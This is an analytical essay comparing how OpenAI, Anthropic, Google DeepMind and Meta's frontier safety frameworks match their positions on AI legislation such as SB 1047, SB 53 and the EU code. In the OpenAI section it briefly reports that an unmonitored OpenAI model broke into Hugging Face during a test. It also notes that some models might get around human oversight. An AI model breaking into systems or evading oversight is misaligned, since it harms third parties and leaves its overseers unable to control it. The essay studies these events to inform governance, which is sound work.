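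Heim and Koessler recommended a similar arrangement, with compute as the filter and test results as the basis for precautions. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. In the 2023 draft, finding exploits qualified a model for that level only if it could do so across all software projects. OpenAI had therefore made this part of the definition easier to meet, so it requires precautions sooner. A doubling of effective compute is not known to have played any part in the decision.

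Google DeepMind revised its framework in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The framework is built around "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions of these levels and added more detail on how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. The 2026 version added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. These changes all concern what a model can do. Google DeepMind has not publicly proposed its sixfold interval as a template for legislation.

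### Plans without a compute trigger

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025, including those of Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

Meta's February 2025 framework starts with the catastrophes the company wants to prevent, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Meta works out how someone might cause each one, then assesses whether a model would significantly help them. Microsoft screens its most advanced models with general capability tests and examines the strongest models more closely. xAI relies more on scores on particular benchmarks. None of the three is known to schedule its tests by growth in compute.

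Microsoft's preference for capability tests matches its lobbying on the EU's threshold. xAI has its own safety plan, and its decision to sign the safety chapter of the EU's code is consistent with that, but the company has said too little about American bills for a fuller comparison.

### The Future of Life Institute's record of lobbying

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, has compared what each company said or did about the EU AI Act, SB 1047, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and federal preemption. Where it found no position, it wrote "no public stance". The comparison does not score the positions or check them against the companies' safety plans.

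The institute also recorded the companies' 2025 positions on whether federal law should override state AI laws. OpenAI and Meta wanted it to, Anthropic opposed the idea, and Google warned that state rules could hinder innovation. The institute found no public position from xAI.

The record is less reliable on why companies opposed a bill. It attributes to OpenAI the argument that SB 1047's outside evaluations and incident reports would harm innovation, but OpenAI's letter to Senator Wiener did not criticize those provisions. It also attributes to Meta an objection to licensing requirements, which SB 1047 did not contain.

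A bigger problem is that the institute sometimes uses a trade association's position as evidence of a member's. Its entry for Google on SB 53 describes TechNet's opposition, and its entry for Meta on the RAISE Act lists three affiliated groups. Members can disagree with their association, as Anthropic has with TechNet. The comparison is a useful guide to which side a company took, but the three tests must be applied to the company's own words.

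### The four companies compared

| Company | Compute trigger in its own plan | Overlap between plan and law | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, in the 2023 draft | Large, including outside audits | Opposed a state role in 2024, sought a substitute in 2025, backed yearly audits in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Yes, from 2023 until the 2026 rewrite | Large | Accepted part of it in 2024, then asked for more, with a retreat in October 2026 |
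| Google DeepMind | Yes, in 2024, as an aim | Partial, because the plan promised little | Signed the EU's code but opposed the strictest state bills |
| Meta | No | Partial | Refused the EU's code and wanted preemption of state laws |

### OpenAI

OpenAI has been consistent about compute. Its 2023 draft safety plan called for testing when effective compute doubled. That year, Altman told the Senate that a compute threshold would be the easiest kind to define, though he thought a capability threshold would be more accurate. The company did not object to SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, and it later built one of its own frameworks around the legal thresholds.

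OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is much harder to reconcile with its safety plan. In December 2023, OpenAI promised to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to stop developing one if that risk stayed above "high". It also wrote that "qualified, independent third-parties" would audit its test results and safeguards. SB 1047 would have required a safety plan, tests before release and yearly independent audits, and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk.

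OpenAI's safety plan only partly matched SB 1047. Under the plan, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group, its leadership or its board would have decided how often to hold audits, and the auditors would have checked the company's tests rather than its compliance with a statute. SB 1047 also added penalties, lawsuits and shutdown requirements. A company that objected only to those additions could have asked legislators to remove them, as Anthropic did, but OpenAI argued that California should leave the subject to the federal government.

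OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* gives nobody outside the company the power to enforce it. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, considers this version clearer than the draft but concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

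OpenAI's best defense is that it wanted the same duties in federal law. Its June 2026 blueprint makes it more likely that the company meant this, but the blueprint came two years after OpenAI had a chance to accept the same kind of duty in California. Critics can also rightly reply that there was no comparable federal bill to support in 2024 and 2025, so the practical effect of OpenAI's position was to leave its promises voluntary.

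OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its plan. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and make sure it did not meaningfully increase the danger. The exception is understandable, since a careful company can lose customers to less careful rivals. But a law binding all frontier developers would reduce that pressure, so the exception is a good argument for the kind of law OpenAI resisted.

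Another defense is that statutes change too slowly, and OpenAI's own plan did become outdated quickly. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was replacing a framework that mostly dated from December 2023 because it no longer fit its newest systems. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. It also made a new form of monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, which requires roughly 20 percent more compute.

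The same episode shows the weakness of leaving these decisions to the company. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. A detailed statute might not have required the right kind of monitoring either, but an outside evaluator could have asked why a model with access to tools was running unmonitored. A law can also let companies change their methods, as SB 53 does by allowing developers to rewrite their frameworks if they publish and justify the changes.

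The framework OpenAI wrote for legal compliance has a related gap. Its risk assessments apply to released covered models, but to internal models only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. The Hugging Face hack involved an unreleased model in a test. OpenAI can cover such models under its Preparedness Framework, but it is freer to change that plan.

In November 2026, OpenAI partly fulfilled its 2023 promise of outside scrutiny. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. That arrangement is voluntary, but OpenAI now also accepts legally required yearly audits, so its position matches its plan far better than it did in 2024. The main remaining difference is over how often outsiders should evaluate the models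 themselves, a point OpenAI contested in Massachusetts.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's safety plan used a compute trigger for more than two years, and the company accepted compute thresholds in both California bills. In June 2026 it proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for federal law, four months after it began the rewrite that removed compute from its own plan. The two decisions are compatible because a law has to identify which companies must write reports, while Anthropic already knows it is a frontier developer and needs only a schedule for its reports.

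Anthropic's safety plan overlapped heavily with California's bills, because it was already the kind of protocol that SB 1047 would have required. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to pause training or delay a release if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Under the company's July 2024 proposals, California could have acted if Anthropic broke that promise, but normally could not have acted just because the plan was weak.

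Anthropic argued that neither companies nor officials yet knew enough to enforce detailed rules. Its own first year is good evidence for this, since a strict regulator might have punished it for finishing tests three days late, although the extra time improved them. However, in one area of risk, Anthropic did not establish the buffer meant to ensure that a model could not reach a dangerous level between tests. This supports the critics, because an outside reviewer with access to the tests could have raised the problem before the company disclosed it.

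Anthropic's 2026 rewrite conflicted more seriously with its original promise. In 2023, the company wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse dangerous models of its own. By 2026, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the stricter industry standard unilaterally. It now promises to delay highly capable models if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. It may also pause in other circumstances but has not promised to.

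Anthropic justified this by arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research center GovAI, said it was better to be honest about such limits than to keep commitments the company would not follow. It also warned that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own plans, and noted that Anthropic's new reports still relied largely on information from the company.

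Anthropic says it cannot bear the burden of caution alone. That argument leads naturally to binding law, and the company's lobbying mostly follows from its plan. The 2026 policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for their systems' safety and whether that case is adequate. In Massachusetts, Anthropic supported outside evaluations of all large frontier developers at least every 120 days. Its own policy requires a full external review of a risk report only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one, or if a model crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. Anthropic was therefore asking for a law stricter than its voluntary plan, which is consistent with its argument that it cannot act alone.

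The plan also includes a yearly third-party review of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. This closely resembles the audit in the Illinois law. Both cover compliance, but not whether the company's conclusions about risk are right.

Anthropic's leaked October draft bill departs from this pattern because it proposed weaker rules on evaluators for the industry than Anthropic had written for itself. Under its own policy, Anthropic must choose external reviewers with significant experience in testing for dangerous capabilities. Neither the reviewing organization nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve the choice. The draft bill set no standard of competence for evaluators and would have let them certify themselves.

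Anthropic could reply that a young profession needs room to develop, since its policy acknowledges that no well-established organizations or procedures exist for this work. That is a reason to introduce standards gradually, but it does not explain why the draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set them later. Apart from the draft, Anthropic's positions match its plans more closely than the other three companies' positions match theirs, partly because it has asked for outside enforcement as its voluntary promises have become more conditional.

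### Google DeepMind

Google's position on compute in EU regulation differed from its own safety plan. In October 2023, it told EU legislators that compute was unsuitable for determining risk. Seven months later, Google DeepMind planned to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute.

Google has a good case that its position matched Google DeepMind's safety plan. Google DeepMind defined effective compute as "a measure of the performance of a foundation model", which combines compute with model size, data and better algorithms. In 2023, Google had complained that a simple FLOP count ignored most of these factors and had asked for triggers based on performance. Google DeepMind's plan also based decisions about precautions on tests of specific dangerous capabilities.

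This removes the contradiction about FLOP counts but not the whole difficulty. A sixfold rise in effective compute does not show that a model is dangerous, and Google DeepMind used it only to decide when to check for danger. Heim and Koessler would use a legal compute threshold in the same way. Google DeepMind therefore accepted in its plan that a rough measure related to scale can be good enough for this purpose, a possibility that Google did not consider in its 2023 paper.

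Google DeepMind's framework overlapped less with SB 1047 than OpenAI's or Anthropic's did. If a model reached a warning level before the right safeguards were ready, the company would pause its development or release, or adopt additional measures such as more precise tests. The bill would likewise have required tests and safeguards before release. But the company called its framework exploratory and did not aim to have it working until early 2025. It promised only to explore how to involve independent third parties, while SB 1047 would have required yearly audits.

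Google therefore did not contradict its safety plan when it opposed mandatory outside testing, because the plan did not promise any. Its objections to the burden of SB 1047 and to a patchwork of state laws are also compatible with the plan. Critics reply that this kind of consistency is easy to achieve, since a company that commits itself to very little can oppose almost any duty without contradicting itself, and Google DeepMind had chosen the longest compute interval of the three.

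Google later reluctantly accepted some outside enforcement by signing the EU's code of practice, which requires it to send its framework and model reports to the AI Office. The AI Act would have bound it anyway. Google's opposition to the Massachusetts proposal suggests that it still does not want regular outside evaluations of its models, but it has not publicly explained how those evaluations would conflict with its current framework.

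### Meta

Meta has never used compute as a trigger in its published plan and is not known to have objected to its use as one in any law, so there is no conflict under the trigger test. Meta could reasonably have proposed thresholds based on harmful outcomes, like those in its own framework, but it is not known to have done so.

Meta published its safety framework about four months after the veto of SB 1047. During the debate over the bill, it had only promised, in Seoul that year, to write one setting out how it would test its models and when their risks would be intolerable. Meta complained that the bill would require companies to meet standards that did not exist, but the lack of agreed standards had not stopped it from making that voluntary promise.

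Meta can fairly reply that a promise and a legal duty have different consequences. If it tests a model badly under its own plan, it can improve the test, but under SB 1047 it might have had to defend the test in court after someone else modified its model and caused a disaster. That liability went well beyond anything in Meta's later framework, and it mattered more to Meta than to its competitors because Meta published model weights that it could not recall.

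The critics answer that the plan and the bill would often have led to the same decision. Under its 2025 framework, Meta would not release a model that gave significant help toward one of the catastrophes it had identified, unless it could reduce the risk. SB 1047 would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company that follows its framework would already hold back most of the models the bill was meant to stop, so the bill would mainly have added a way for courts to examine close cases and careless tests.

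Meta has resisted that outside judgment more consistently than the other three companies. It refused to sign the EU's code, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and it supported federal preemption of state AI laws. Meta objected that the code went beyond the AI Act, which could justify not signing, but it has not proposed another way for an outsider to enforce its framework. SB 53 provides limited outside enforcement for any company that exceeds both its compute and revenue thresholds. If Meta trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, California can fine it up to $1 million for failing to follow its own framework.
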